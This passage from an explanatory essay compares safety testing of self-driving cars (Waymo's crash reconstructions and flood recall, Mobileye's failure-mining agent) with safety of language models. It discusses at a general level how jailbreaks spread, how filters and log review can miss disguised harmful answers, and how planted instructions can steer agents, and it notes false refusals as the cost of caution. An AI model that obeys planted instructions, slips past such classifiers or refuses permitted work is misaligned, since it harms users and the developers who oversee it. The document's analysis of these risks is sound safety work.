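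Developers can also create rare situations in simulation and vary them. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to react. This is good evidence that the software avoids many mistakes that kill people, but weaker evidence about mistakes that only the software makes. For example, a set of human crashes is unlikely to include a driver who passed a school bus out of concern about blocking it.

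Mobileye's procedure combines both methods. The company has built an AI agent called Meteor, described by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, that analyzes a driving model's failures and tries to group them into named classes.

1. The agent looks at a failure and proposes a cause. In one example, it suggests that the model detects people reliably only when it can see the head, torso and legs.
2. It writes searches for other scenes where this would matter, such as people whose feet are out of sight behind a car hood.
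3. It runs the searches on an archive of millions of hours of driving. A vision-language model has already described each clip in about 120 words and scored it for qualities such as rarity and visibility.
4. It tests the driving model on the scenes it finds. If the errors are much worse than average, the agent accepts that the failure is repeatable. If not, the original failure was probably a fluke.
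5. It passes the scenes on for training. When the archive contains too few, a generative model produces more, for example by changing the weather or the time of day.

The fourth step also tests the explanation, since a wrong guess about the cause should produce searches that find scenes the model handles well.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua think that the long tail of driving is huge but "enumerable" with tools like this. Koopman, by contrast, thinks there may be too many surprises to find and fix one at a time. Waymo's experience gives some support to Koopman's view. The company had named freeway construction zones as a problem by June and changed its software, but it had more incidents with closed lanes in the fall. A single class such as construction zones can contain its own long tail, including ramp signs, gaps between cones and police slowing the traffic. Mobileye's agent also starts from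 failures on the training data, so it can't find a class that is absent from that data.

Still, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether a procedure like Mobileye's would have prevented the later incidents. Waymo may already use something similar, and the fall incidents may have had different causes from the spring ones.

The fastest method is to restrict where the car drives. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but slowed down instead of stopping. That day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The company was still working on a final fix when it filed the report in May.

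Restricting where a car drives raises coverage without adding examples, because the car no longer encounters some of the situations it would handle badly. The restriction also makes the service less useful. Waymo could take its cars off freeways overnight, but its passengers then had to take slower routes.

### How language models differ

Attackers are the most important difference between driving and language models. Construction crews create unusual cone layouts by accident, so the danger from a rare layout is limited by how often it occurs. Someone could set out cones as a prank, but they would have to do it on the road, where people could see them, and would affect only the cars that passed. A person with a working jailbreak can use it at any time, from anywhere, and share it with thousands of others. The rarity of a failure in ordinary use therefore offers little protection when a language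 model is under attack. Evidence from driving applies much better to mistakes that ordinary users run into by accident than to attacks.

Failures are also easier to see in self-driving cars than in language models. Workers, police and bystanders can see or film a car entering a construction zone, and operators must report crashes to the regulator. When a model gives someone dangerous instructions, the person who wanted them may be the only one who sees them. The developer can search its records of conversations, but its method for recognizing harmful answers may miss the same disguised cases that the model missed. If people run the model on their own computers, the developer has no records to search.

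Restricting use is also harder for language models than for self-driving cars. A robotaxi can tell from its map which roads are freeways, and passengers can't disguise them. Anthropic's classifiers block questions about biological weapons, but they have to identify the subject from text that the attacker wrote. Repairs depend on who controls the system. Waymo owns its cars and replaced the software on the whole affected fleet in about two weeks. A developer can update a model on its own servers just as quickly, but can't recall downloaded copies of an open model.

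The right action is also easier to determine from traffic law than from the idea of harm. A car should wait for a school bus with flashing red lights no matter who is in the car. But whether a model should explain how a poison works may depend on who is asking and why, and that information is often missing. Rare cases are therefore harder to label, as well as to find, in language-model safety than in driving.

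Other differences favor language models. A car can often stop safely, but stopping on a freeway can cause a crash. Refusing to answer in a chat is almost always physically safe, except when someone urgently needs help, so a developer can accept many mistakes on the side of caution, with false refusals as the main drawback. A driver, human or artificial, often has to act in a fraction of a second, while a chat model can take several seconds to respond, which leaves time for a second model to check the answer before the user sees it.

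Testing is also easier for language models, because a written test request can be identical to a user's, whereas a simulated construction zone only resembles a real one. Developers can cheaply generate thousands of variations and run them on the actual model. Mobileye's procedure should therefore transfer well to known types of jailbreak and misconduct. Pretraining also helps, because its text covers an enormous range of situations that never appear in the safety examples.

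Some of these advantages shrink when a model works as an agent. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. Testing it requires realistic copies of email systems, databases and other software, which are harder to build than a list of requests. Its mistakes can take effect before anyone reviews them. In these respects, an agent is more like a car than a chat assistant is, though attackers can still plant instructions in the documents it reads.
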